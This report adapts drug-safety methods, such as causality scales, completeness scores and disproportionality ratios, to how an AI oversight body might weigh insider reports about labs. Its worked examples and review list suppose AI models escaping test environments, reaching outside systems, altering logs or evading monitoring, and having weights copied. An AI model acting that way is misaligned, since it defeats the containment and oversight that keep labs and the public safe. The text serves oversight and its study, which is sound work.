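The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, have a system for grading suspected drug reactions, called WHO-UMC. An assessor reads the case and judges whether a causal link between the drug and the reaction is certain, probable, possible or unlikely. If the assessor can't judge, the grade is "conditional" when more information is on its way and "unassessable" otherwise. The guidance is deliberately loose, as Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) note in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, so the grade is mostly an expert's overall impression.

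A rating of "certain" is very rare. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* that it requires a positive rechallenge, and they found evidence of one in only 0.4% of the FAERS reports released in 2024.

The Naranjo score, published in 1981, replaces the overall impression with ten questions. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) lists them with their points.

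| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
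| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the patient's body? | +1 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 |

"Don't know" always scores zero. A total of nine or more means the link is definite, five to eight probable, one to four possible, and zero or less doubtful.

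For the patient who had liver failure two weeks after starting a new arthritis drug, the timing scores 2 and the laboratory tests 1, which makes the link possible. If the doctor rules out viruses, alcohol and other drugs, the total rises to 5, or probable. If the patient also recovers after stopping the drug and falls ill again after restarting it, the total is 8, which is still only probable. The remaining point is given for earlier reports, which a new reaction doesn't have, so the scoring makes it harder to confirm the discoveries that regulators most want to make. Gallagher and colleagues had seven assessors score 40 cases, and only 8 of the 280 results were "definite". They found that "don't know" answers lowered the scores of cases that every assessor considered definite.

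Assessors often disagree even when they use the same fixed list of questions. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. If two assessors agree on 70% of cases and chance alone would give 40%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.5. The table compares WHO-UMC, Naranjo and the Liverpool tool, a flowchart that Gallagher and colleagues designed to improve on Naranjo. It includes results from *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017), which tested ten methods at a Brazilian hospital.

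| Study | Assessors | WHO-UMC | Naranjo | Liverpool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher and colleagues | Seven designers of the Liverpool tool | | 0.44–0.45 | 0.48–0.60 |
| Varallo and colleagues | A pharmacist and three students | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Mouton and colleagues | Four experienced specialists | 0.61 | | 0.27 |

The Liverpool tool worked best for its designers, and in both of the other studies assessors agreed more when they used the looser WHO-UMC system. Each study had only 40 to 48 cases, so the exact figures matter little. FDA reviewers have the same difficulty. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly by FDA staff, describes a test in which three experts only had to separate links that were at least possible from the rest. All three agreed on 61% of the reports.

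Practice seems to help more than a better form. The three experts in Ha and colleagues' study missed their target for agreement in a trial round. They talked through their differences, met the target in a second round, and reached a kappa of 0.76 in the main study. Ha and colleagues then compared the experts' majority view with the grades of four AI models from 2025 and early 2026, and kappa ranged from 0.37 to 0.64. Even the best setup was poor at recognising "possible" cases, the grade most thin reports would get. Newer models may do better.

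An oversight body for AI labs should be wary of giving reports points for credibility, since two officials could easily reach different totals. It would do better to use a few broad grades, including "conditional", and have its staff grade the same practice reports every few months and discuss where their grades differ. The invented message about a model that "keeps getting out of its test environment" would be conditional, because a reply from the sender could raise or lower its grade.

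### Scoring how much a report contains

The vigiGrade score measures how complete a report is, whatever its conclusion. Christ, Dubrall and colleagues (2026), who adapted it for European data in *Vigi4Eudra-score*, describe how it works. Every report starts at 1, and each missing item multiplies the score by a fixed amount:

- by 0.5 if there is no information on the time between taking the drug and the reaction;
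- by 0.7 for each of the patient's age, the patient's sex, the outcome, and the reason for taking the drug;
- by 0.9 for each of the dose, the country, the reporter's profession, the type of report, and the free-text account.

A report that lacks all of these items scores 0.07. A report counts as well documented if it scores 0.8 or more, so it can lack two minor items (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) but no major ones. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* cites an analysis of 3.3 million VigiBase reports from 2007 to 2012, in which 13% were well documented. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that the median score since 2015 has been 0.35, the score of a report that lacks both the timing and the outcome. Drug safety monitoring therefore relies mostly on reports that fall short of its own standard for good documentation.

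The penalties show what the score's designers thought an assessor needs most. A missing date can halve the score, while not knowing the reporter's profession lowers it by only a tenth, to 0.9 for an otherwise complete report.

A complete report can still be false, since a liar can supply every detail. Completeness mostly determines whether anyone can assess the report at all. Ranking AI insiders' reports by completeness would also penalise people who left out details to protect themselves. A completeness score is more useful for deciding what to ask next, such as when the event happened, which system was involved, and how the person knows.

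The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses completeness as one of several marks of evidence in vigiRank, a statistical model that decides which suspicions its staff read first. The model looks at all the reports about one drug and one reaction, and considers:

- how many are nearly complete (vigiGrade of at least 0.9);
- how many arrived in the past three years;
- how many include a free-text account;
- how many countries show an unusual number of them;
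- whether the reaction makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports.

The model multiplies each mark by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a score between 0.011 and 0.34. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) gives a fictional example in which eight reports from several countries score 0.19. A pair with only the unusual share, the mark that regulators traditionally relied on, scores 0.023.

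Caster and colleagues tested the model on real decisions. In May 2014, staff began reading drug-reaction pairs in order of score, highest first. The researchers compared the results with those from 2009 to 2013, when pairs were picked by the unusual share alone.

| | vigiRank | Unusual share alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that staff read | 194 | 1,592 |
| Sent for in-depth assessment | 18 | 215 |
| Became signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |

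About a third of in-depth assessments produced a signal with vigiRank, compared with about 9% before. The difference is probably real, but it is based on six signals. The centre had also changed its staff and working methods between the two periods, and the people who tested the model had designed it. A signal was a suspicion that experts decided to share with other countries, so the test doesn't show that more of the suspicions were true.

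A similar method can rank single reports. *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization* describes a model that ranks long accounts of several unlisted reactions above short reports of one known reaction. That would suit doctors better than AI insiders, who may write little because they are afraid. An oversight body also has no past signals to learn the weights from. It could start by recording a few features of each suspicion, such as whether reports come from different teams (the equivalent of different countries), and how each case ends. After some years, it could check which features had predicted the outcomes.

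### When one report is enough

Medicine usually ranks anecdotes near the bottom of its hierarchy of evidence. Aronson and Hauben (2006) argue in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* that a well-documented case can sometimes prove that a drug caused a reaction, without a confirming study. They describe four types of such cases and compare each to catching a criminal. Each type has a rough counterpart in AI.

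| Conclusive case in medicine | How the culprit is caught | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A kidney stone made almost entirely of the drug | At the scene of the crime | The model's own files on an outside machine |
| Tissue damage where a cancer drug leaked during an injection | Seen committing the crime | A recording of the model's commands as it enters another system |
| A skin reaction to light that testers can reproduce with the drug and not without it | By recreating the crime scene | The same model escapes from a copy of the test environment, but fails once engineers close the suspected gap |
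| An infection with the same microbe as the vaccine contained | By DNA at the scene | A secret string that staff planted in the test environment turns up outside it |

Aronson and Hauben warn that a suspected cause may be present without having caused the harm. A stone that contains only a little of the drug may have formed for another reason and picked up the drug later. Likewise, the model's files could be on the outside machine because an employee copied them there. Even a conclusive case can't show how often something happens. One proven escape establishes that containment failed, but estimating the failure rate also requires counting the runs.

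In all four types, the physical evidence establishes what happened, and the reporter's identity hardly matters. Suppose a contractor had anonymously told the State Department in August 2026 that an AI model was submitting visa applications on the department's website. The department could have searched its records for those applications without knowing who the contractor was. A thin message isn't conclusive by itself, but an investigator can use it to find conclusive evidence.

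### What gives an insider's report weight

The weight of a report depends on how many times more likely someone would be to send it if the problem were real than if it weren't. This number is called the likelihood ratio. If disgruntled employees would send a message either way, its ratio is near 1, and even an alarming message of this kind shouldn't change anyone's mind.

First-hand observation raises the ratio because a story can change each time someone retells it. If each retelling has an 80% chance of preserving the important facts, a story that reaches the sender through two other people is accurate 64% of the time. An engineer who read the logs could still misunderstand them, but hearing about them from a colleague adds another chance of misunderstanding. "How do you know?" is therefore one of the best questions to ask, and senders can often answer it without giving their names.

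People tend to overestimate how much a date and the name of a system add to a report by themselves, since anyone can invent them. These details are useful because they let an investigator prove the report wrong. If the sender says that a particular model reached the internet on 14 October and complete logs for that day contain no record of it, the report loses most of its credibility.

Predictions can be even more useful because the body can test them without asking the lab. Suppose the sender writes that the lab will move the model to a new testing system next Monday. If an insider has a 90% chance of being right about this and an outsider has a 10% chance, a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9. "There will be another incident soon" has a ratio close to 1 because almost anyone could predict it. But the correct prediction about Monday mainly shows that the sender has inside knowledge,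 and is much weaker evidence that the model escaped.

Documents help most when somebody else can find the original. A ticket number, the title of a test report or the name of a chat channel may be better than an attached copy, because copies can be forged and may contain hidden marks that identify the leaker. A body with the power to demand records can ask the lab for the original. It should request a wider batch that includes the document, because a request for one obscure file could expose the few people who knew about it.

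A statement against the sender's own interest, such as "I approved the settings that let it out," also deserves extra weight, because people rarely invent stories that make themselves look bad. Such an admission counts for more in a confidential report, where the body knows the sender's name, than in an anonymous one, where it puts the sender at little risk. The body should also consider what the sender might gain, such as a reward or a rival's embarrassment, though people with mixed motives are often right.

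### Claims that a person should always review

Some drug reactions are so serious that regulators don't wait for a pattern. EMA keeps a list of designated medical events, which includes toxic epidermal necrolysis, the skin disease described earlier. EMA's *Signal management* page calls the list a safety net, which staff use to focus on reports that deserve special attention "irrespective of statistical criteria". The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population. This makes sense, because one heart attack in a patient taking a new drug is weak evidence that the drug caused it, while toxic epidermal necrolysis is very rare and drugs cause most cases.

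An oversight body for AI could keep a similar list of claims that are serious, unlikely to have an innocent explanation and possible to check. Six seem worth including:

- *A model reached a system outside the environment it was allowed to use.* The owner of that system may not know, and its records could confirm the claim. Failed attempts, such as those in Anthropic's escape tests, are too common to include.
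- *Someone, or a model, copied a model's weights without permission.* Nobody can reliably recall a copy, so a slow response could cost far more than a wasted review.
- *A model altered its logs or got around its monitoring.* When this happens, as it did in the Hugging Face breach, the records that a lab would use to rebut other reports become less reliable too.
- *Staff destroyed, changed or hid safety evidence that a regulator or outside evaluator had requested.* More evidence may disappear while the body deliberates. It can tell the lab to preserve its records before deciding whether to believe the sender.
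- *A lab is using or selling a model that it knows can help people make weapons of mass destruction, and its safeguards don't work.* The possible harm is extreme, and there should be test results to examine.
- *A lab punished someone for reporting a danger, or told staff not to report one.* This matters even if the original danger was minor, because it suppresses later reports, as in the earlier example of lab A.

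Review here means that a person reads the report, asks the sender a question if possible, and records why the body did or didn't pursue it. It doesn't require a full investigation. Forecasts and complaints about an executive's attitude would go through the ordinary process unless they included one of these claims. The invented message belongs on the list as long as "getting out" might mean that the model reached another system. When a message is ambiguous, the body should assume the serious meaning until the sender clarifies it.

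EMA publishes its list and revises it with experience. If an AI body did the same, some senders would learn which words attract attention. That seems acceptable, since using them would only guarantee that a report is read carefully.

### What anonymity costs, and what an inbox restores

When a report is anonymous, the body can't check whether the sender ever worked at the lab, whether their earlier reports were accurate, or what they stand to gain. For a thin report, the worst problem is that the body can't ask the sender questions, because a missing date or system name is often all it would take to turn a vague worry into something an investigator can look up.

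An anonymous two-way inbox like the European Commission's lets the body receiving a report question the sender, and good questions can partly replace the credibility checks. The body could ask what the lab calls its containment tests, or which error message appears when a model tries to reach a blocked address, and compare the answer with documents it already holds. A correct answer shows that the sender has access to inside knowledge, though it could have come from a friend. The body should ask for one detail at a time and explain that the sender can decline, because several answers that are harmless on their own may together identify the sender.

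Corporate hotline investigators generally confirm a larger share of named reports than of anonymous ones. Difficulty in following up could produce this gap even if anonymous senders are just as truthful. Suppose half of all reports are true, whether named or anonymous. If investigators can confirm 80% of the true named reports and only 50% of the true anonymous ones, they will confirm 40% of all named reports and 25% of all anonymous ones. If half of the anonymous senders then answer questions through an inbox, and investigators can confirm their true reports as often as named ones, the anonymous rate rises to about 33%.

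Named and anonymous reports may also concern different things, since people have more reason to hide when they accuse someone powerful. Hotline figures from ordinary companies include many complaints about pay and personal conduct, so they are a poor guide to reports about AI models. No figures from AI channels have been published, so an oversight body should record whether each report it receives was named, confidential, anonymous with an inbox or anonymous without one, and whether the claim was confirmed, refuted or left undetermined. If anonymous reports are more often undetermined but no more often refuted, the problem is the difficulty of following up on them, not the honesty of the people who send them.

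### When two reports are really one

A second report can make a weak one much stronger, but only if it adds information. Drug regulators usually worry about duplicates. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* cites an estimate that 2.5% of VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates, based on the half that had enough information to check. The rate was 5% for deaths and 11% for cases from published literature, so the most striking cases are the most likely to be counted twice. Panajotovikj and Mestres used a different method and removed about 7% of VigiBase, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how duplicates are defined.

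The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's software for finding duplicates compares two explanations for each pair of reports: they describe the same case, or they describe unrelated ones. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* that a match on a rarely reported drug counts for more than a match on paracetamol, because unrelated reports often share a common drug. By the same reasoning, two AI reports probably share a source if both misspell the name of the same internal tool, but a shared mention of an "escape" is only weak evidence of that.

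The newest version of the duplicate-detection software had millions of structured reports to learn from, yet only 54% of the pairs of drug reports it flagged were true duplicates, compared with 92% for vaccine reports. It found between 40% and 86% of the known drug duplicates, depending on the test set. Ball, Talal and colleagues report that FDA reviewers accept this kind of software more readily than software that assesses causation, partly because a person can easily check a suggested match. An oversight body could use software to suggest related messages, but a person should decide whether to merge them.

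The aim is also somewhat different for AI. A regulator who wants to count medical cases should merge two doctors' reports of the same patient. When two engineers separately watch the same escape, their reports also describe one event, but together they make it much likelier that the event happened, and merging them and discarding one would lose that confirmation. The body should therefore count events and witnesses separately. It should also look for dependent reports, which trace back to the same rumour, news story or person, because ten people who heard about an escape from the same colleague amount to little more than one witness.

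### Working through the invented message

The body can most easily combine a report with what it already believes by using odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The body multiplies its existing odds by the report's likelihood ratio to get the new odds, then converts those back into a probability.

The body first has to decide exactly what it is estimating. After the incidents that labs found in 2026, the chance that some model at a large lab has ever left its test environment is well above 5%. Suppose the body is instead estimating a stronger claim, that a particular lab's new model has repeatedly left its test environment and the lab hasn't fixed the problem, and that it initially gives this claim a 5% chance. Suppose also that someone is six times as likely to send the invented message if the claim is true as if it is false.

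| What the body receives | Calculation | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The invented message | 6 to 19 | 24% |
| A second, independent report of equal weight | 36 to 19 | 65% |
| Instead, a second report that repeats the same rumour, with a ratio of 1.2 | 7.2 to 19 | 27% |

One thin message raises the chance from one in 20 to about one in four. That could easily justify asking the lab for its containment logs, though it is far from proof. The rumour has a ratio slightly above 1 because people may be a little more willing to repeat a story that fits what they have seen.

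Whether the second report is independent matters more here than almost anything else the body could learn about it. If officials think there is an even chance that the second sender only heard the rumour, the estimate is about 46%, halfway between 65% and 27%. Asking both senders how they know could raise or lower it substantially.

If the first sender never answers questions, the estimate should fall only slightly, so silence alone is not a good reason to close the file. Suppose a sender whose claim is true has a 50% chance of replying, because many are afraid to, and any other sender has a 30% chance. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 50/70, or about 0.71, which lowers the estimate from 24% to 18%.

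All of these inputs are illustrative. The next table shows how much the result of a single report depends on them.

| Initial chance | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 6 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 17% |
| 5% | 10% | 24% | 51% |
| 20% | 33% | 60% | 83% |

The body could estimate the initial chance from audits, incidents that labs have disclosed, and confidential surveys of randomly chosen staff. The ratio is harder to estimate. Its numerator is the chance that a real problem produces such a report, which the body could estimate by checking how often insiders had reported problems that came to light in other ways. Its denominator is the chance of getting such a report when there is no problem, for which refuted reports give a rough guide.

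Once the body has closed enough cases, it can base its starting estimates on them. If 24 of its last 100 first-hand but undated reports proved true, its starting estimate for the next one is about 24%. Until then, several officials should each write down an estimate before they discuss a report. If even the lowest estimate would justify requesting logs, they don't need to settle whose is right.

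## Disproportionality analysis: the arithmetic and the data it needs

A large drug regulator receives too many reports for its staff to weigh each one, so it needs a quick way to choose which combinations of drug and reaction to examine. Disproportionality analysis picks out reactions that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. It needs only four counts, so an oversight body could run it on reports about AI labs in a few minutes, but the body would probably receive too few reports for the result to mean much.

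### Why regulators compare shares

Regulators who rely on voluntary reports seldom know how many people a drug harmed or how many took it, so they usually can't calculate its rate of harm. Instead, they compare the share of each drug's reports that describe a particular harm. If liver failure makes up 10% of the reports about one painkiller and 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the difference needs an explanation.

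Comparing shares also cancels out some underreporting. If doctors report every problem with the painkiller half as often as they should, its liver reports and its other reports both halve, and the share stays the same. Doctors may also report liver failure more readily than headaches, but that roughly cancels out too, as long as they do so equally for every drug. A habit that affects one drug and one reaction together doesn't cancel out, such as the rush, after the television programme described earlier, to report suicide among people taking antidepressants.

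### One table, four measures

Suppose a database holds 20,000 reports. Of the 200 reports about one drug, 20 mention a particular event. Of the 19,800 reports about other drugs, 198 mention it.

| | Name the event | Name only other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 (a) | 180 (b) | 200 |
| All other drugs | 198 (c) | 19,602 (d) | 19,800 |
| Total | 218 | 19,782 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports, a/(a + b), by its share of all other reports, c/(c + d). In this example, the shares are 10% and 1%, so the PRR is 10.

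The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. Its formula is ad/bc, which here gives (20 × 19,602) / (180 × 198), or 11. The ROR and PRR are close when the event is rare, and the choice between them is partly national habit. British regulators use the PRR and the Dutch centre uses the ROR, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*.

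The information component (IC) compares the number of reports that name both the drug and the event with the number expected if the two were unrelated. Since 218 of the 20,000 reports name the event, the expected count among the drug's 200 reports is 2.18. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count, so it is zero when the counts are equal and rises by one each time the ratio doubles. The plain formula gives log₂(20/2.18), or about 3.2. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre adds half a report to both counts first, which gives log₂(20.5/2.68), or about 2.9.

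Adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts is a simple form of shrinkage, which pulls ratios based on few reports towards 1. This keeps a single stray report from looking as alarming as a hundred. Suppose staff expect 0.01 reports of some combination and receive one. The raw ratio is 100, but the shrunken ratio is 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9. If they expect one report and receive 100, the raw ratio is also 100, but the shrunken ratio is 67.

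The statistician William DuMouchel developed a more elaborate version that uses the whole database to determine how much to shrink. The method estimates how widely the ratios of observed to expected reports vary across all combinations of drug and event, then balances that general pattern against the count for each combination. If most ratios are close to 1, it takes many reports to move the estimate for one combination far from 1. The result is the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which people read as a ratio of observed to expected reports. The table above isn't enough to calculate it, because it also depends on every other combination in the database.

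### Where to set the threshold

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed a rule that researchers still use. A combination counts as a statistical signal if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts depart from what chance would produce. If the drug and the event are unrelated, it reaches 4 a little less than 5% of the time. In the example above, chi-squared is about 140.

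Evans and colleagues tried the rule on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the United Kingdom. It flagged 481 drug-reaction combinations from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were already known reactions, which suggests that the method finds real problems. Another 13% probably came from the patients' disease. The remaining 17%, or about 82 combinations, needed further evaluation. The trial covered only heavily reported drugs, so it is weak evidence of how the rule performs when reports are scarce.

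The table gives the thresholds listed in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, along with the results for the example.

| Measure | Result in the example | Common threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 10 (95% interval 6.5 to 15.5) | The Evans rule, or at least three reports and a lower limit above 1 |
| ROR | 11 (95% interval 6.8 to 17.8) | At least three reports and a lower limit above 1 |
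| IC | 2.9 (lower limit 2.2) | Lower limit above 0 |
| EBGM | Needs the whole database | Lower limit of the 90% interval at least 2 |

These rules all flag a case as strong as the example, but they can disagree about weaker ones. If staff expect 0.5 reports and receive three, the PRR is about 6 and chi-squared is about 8, so the combination passes the Evans rule. But the lower limit of its IC is about −0.2, so the combination fails the IC test. A regulator most worried about missing a danger might prefer the Evans rule, while one with few reviewers might prefer the IC.

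In studies that compared the methods, the rate of false alarms depended on both the measure and the threshold. An unusual share seems to be a better guide when combined with other evidence, as in the vigiRank trial described earlier.

### A high ratio is not a high risk

A PRR compares shares of reports, so a PRR of 10 does not mean that people who take the drug are ten times as likely to suffer the event. Suppose an antibiotic and a sedative each cause liver failure in one user in 10,000, each has 100,000 users, and doctors report all ten cases for both. The antibiotic also causes rashes, which produce another 990 reports. The sedative causes little else and has only ten other reports. Liver failure makes up 1% of the antibiotic's reports and 50% of the sedative's, so the sedative's PRR compared with the antibiotic is 50, even though both drugs carry the same risk of liver failure and the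 sedative is safer overall.

This mistake appears in published papers. *Safety profiles of methylphenidate, amphetamine, and atomoxetine* states that a PRR of 2 indicates that an event occurs twice as often in users as in the background population. *Comparison of the safety profiles for pirfenidone and nintedanib* states that researchers can interpret the PRR as a relative risk. But other researchers compared disproportionality measures with relative risks from clinical and epidemiological studies and found only weak to moderate correlations, even when they included only the types of reaction best suited to the comparison.

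Misuse of disproportionality analysis has grown because anyone can download a public database and run the calculation. PubMed, an index of medical research, listed about 40 papers on the method from 2017 and 180 from 2021. Researchers examined 100 such papers chosen at random and found that more than two thirds overstated or misinterpreted their findings. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, warn that papers like these cause unjustified alarm and make true signals harder to find.

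Their remedy is READUS-PV, a guideline that 34 experts were recruited to help develop. Its checklist has 32 recommendations for the main text of a paper, to help readers see what the researchers planned, did and found. The guideline covers how researchers describe an analysis, not whether the analysis was sound, so they could follow every recommendation and still study a useless question.

Specialists also disagree about how much the method can do. Some think voluntary reports are too poor to support anything more than a crude screen. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, argue that careful comparisons within groups of similar patients can remove some errors. They agree that no adjustment can turn the result into a relative risk, and that someone must still read the cases.

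### What distorts the ratio

Fusaroli and colleagues illustrate the main errors with four examples from real reports in VigiBase, WHO's database. In each, a correction reverses or substantially changes the first impression.

| Drug and event | Observed and expected reports | After correction | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and muscle breakdown (up to 2003) | 15 and 23 | 14 and 6 | Reports about statins |
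| Insulin and stroke | 167 and 114 | 81 and 166 | Diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke |
| Docetaxel, a cancer drug, and loss of pleasure | 886 and 101 | 67 and 97 | A cluster of dependent reports |
| Tisagenlecleucel, a cancer therapy, and respiratory infection | 3 and 2 | 109 and 83 | A search term that was too narrow |

The venlafaxine example is a case of masking, in which many reports about one product hide a problem with another. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause of muscle breakdown and account for 43% of all reports of it, so a high share of such reports for another drug can look normal. The uncorrected analysis did not flag venlafaxine until 2010, but once Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports of muscle breakdown, venlafaxine's link to the condition was visible in 2003.

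Reports that aren't independent of each other can create a false signal. Nearly all the docetaxel reports (95%) listed the same seven problems, including hair loss, anxiety and pain. Only six other reports in VigiBase listed that combination. The matching docetaxel reports probably came from a single court case, and the signal disappears without them.

The method can also miss a signal that a careful reader would find. Montelukast, an asthma drug, has 31 reports of sensitivity to light, fewer than the 37 expected. But the Uppsala Monitoring Centre identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases in eight countries. Four of the patients recovered after they stopped taking the drug, and in two of them the reaction returned when they took it again. Disproportionality analysis counts those two patients' reports the same as any others.

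### Twelve reports about one lab

Suppose an oversight body receives 60 reports from AI insiders in its first year. Twelve concern lab A, and in four of those the insider says that a model escaped or nearly escaped containment. Of the 48 reports about other labs, eight are about containment.

| | Containment | Other concerns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Other labs | 8 | 40 | 48 |
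| Total | 12 | 48 | 60 |

Containment makes up a third of lab A's reports and a sixth of the other labs', so the PRR is 2.0. Lab A meets two of the three Evans conditions but fails the third, because chi-squared is only 1.7, or 0.8 with the usual correction for small counts. The 95% interval for the PRR runs from 0.7 to 5.5, which is compatible with containment making up a smaller share of lab A's reports than of the other labs', or a much larger one. If the 12 containment reports were assigned at random among the 60, lab A would get four or more about 18% of the time.

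More data would help, but the body would need a lot of it. If it had three times as many reports, 180 in all, with the same shares, chi-squared would only just reach 4 after the correction. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* treats even a database of 500 reports as small.

The small number of labs also matters. A drug regulator compares each drug with thousands of others, most of them unrelated to the reaction in question. Frontier labs build similar systems in similar ways, so they may share a weakness. If a third of the reports about every lab concerned containment, every lab would have a PRR of 1, and the analysis would flag none of them. Masking would also be severe. If a news story about lab B prompted 40 more reports about that lab, 30 of them concerning containment, lab A's PRR would fall from 2.0 to 0.8 even though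 nothing at lab A had changed.

The counts also depend on which reports staff classify as containment failures. Suppose one of lab A's four containment reports says that a model read a file outside its permitted folder. If staff classify it as a security problem instead, the PRR falls to 1.5. If they keep it there and move another of lab A's reports into the containment category, the PRR rises to 2.5. Drug regulators limit this problem with MedDRA, their shared medical vocabulary, but similar cases can still be recorded under different terms, as the respiratory infections in the earlier table show.

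There are several competing vocabularies for classifying AI incidents. The AI Incident Database hosts some that sort incidents by cause and others that sort by harm. Sidhu and colleagues found that its curators had not applied any of them to the whole database. They also point out a problem that medicine rarely has. If a vocabulary is based on today's technology, most incidents may soon end up under "other", but revising it often would make it hard to compare one year with the next. An oversight body should probably classify incidents by what happened, such as "a model reached a system it was not allowed to use", and record the technology separately.

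Dependent reports distort the PRR more in a small collection. If two of lab A's four containment reports describe the same escape, merging them lowers the PRR from 2.0 to 1.6. In the drug example, merging two of the 20 reports would lower it only from 10 to about 9.5. For this calculation, the body should therefore count each event once, however many witnesses report it.

Unequal willingness to report causes a less obvious problem when it varies by topic. Suppose staff at labs A and B each notice 100 problems, 20 of them about containment. Staff at lab B report half of everything, which produces 10 containment reports out of 50. Staff at lab A are more afraid and report a tenth, which produces two out of 10. Both shares are 20%, so lab A's general fear doesn't affect the comparison. Now suppose lab A fires someone for reporting an escape, and its staff become half as likely to report containment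 problems but keep reporting other problems at the same rate. Containment falls to one report in nine, or 11%, and lab A's PRR compared with lab B drops to about 0.6, so lab A now seems to have the better record on containment.

The body does not need the method at this scale. Drug regulators use it because they can't read millions of reports, but two or three people could read these 60 in a day. The four containment reports about lab A deserve attention for what they describe, whatever the PRR is.

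### Reports about AI medical devices

For years, the US FDA has collected reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including some that use AI, in its MAUDE database. Manufacturers must report certain problems, which should make the data better than those from a voluntary system. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI devices.

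A laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but by their counts the four most reported product types account for only 82%. Either way, the reports are heavily concentrated, though this may be because the makers of the two leading products are more diligent about reporting. Nobody can calculate a failure rate because the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

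With their counts, we can try the Evans rule on real reports about AI products. Injuries make up 42 of the glucose monitor's 275 reports and 42 of the 668 reports about the other devices. The PRR is 2.4 and chi-squared is 18, so the rule flags the monitor. But 319 of those 668 reports concern the microbe machine, which has only three injury reports, presumably because it works on laboratory samples rather than patients. Removing this unrelated machine leaves a comparison of 42 of 275 against 39 of 349. The PRR falls to 1.4 and chi-squared to 1.9, so the rule no longer flags the monitor.

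The content of the reports is also poor. About a third lack the date of the event, compared with 22% of reports about medical devices in general. Nearly three quarters don't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43%. The database lists two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but in each case the reporter said the device had nothing to do with the death. One reported injury followed a wrong result from a heart-scan service, which the company traced to a human analyst, not its software.

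Some failures of AI devices can't appear in such reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single patient can tell, since an 80% chance allows for being healthy. Finding the error requires comparing the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group. Many problems with frontier models also show up only across many cases. An engineer who sees a model refuse one instruction can't tell whether it refuses more often than the previous model did.

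A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse events, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or their users may be less able to notice when the devices go wrong.

Device regulators have an agreed set of codes for classifying problems, which AI oversight lacks. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports with an international scheme that has 27 broad categories of device problem, one of them for software. A single software category is too coarse for AI labs, but the scheme's structure of narrower categories within broad ones would suit them. Staff could count reports in broad categories while reports are few, and move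 to narrower ones as the numbers grow.

### Where the method might work

No published study appears to have calculated a PRR or ROR from a database of AI incidents. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a method for testing whether some group is over-represented among complaints about a system. The method requires the operator to know the make-up of all the system's users. Drug regulators usually don't know this about the people who take a drug, but a chatbot company might know it about its users.

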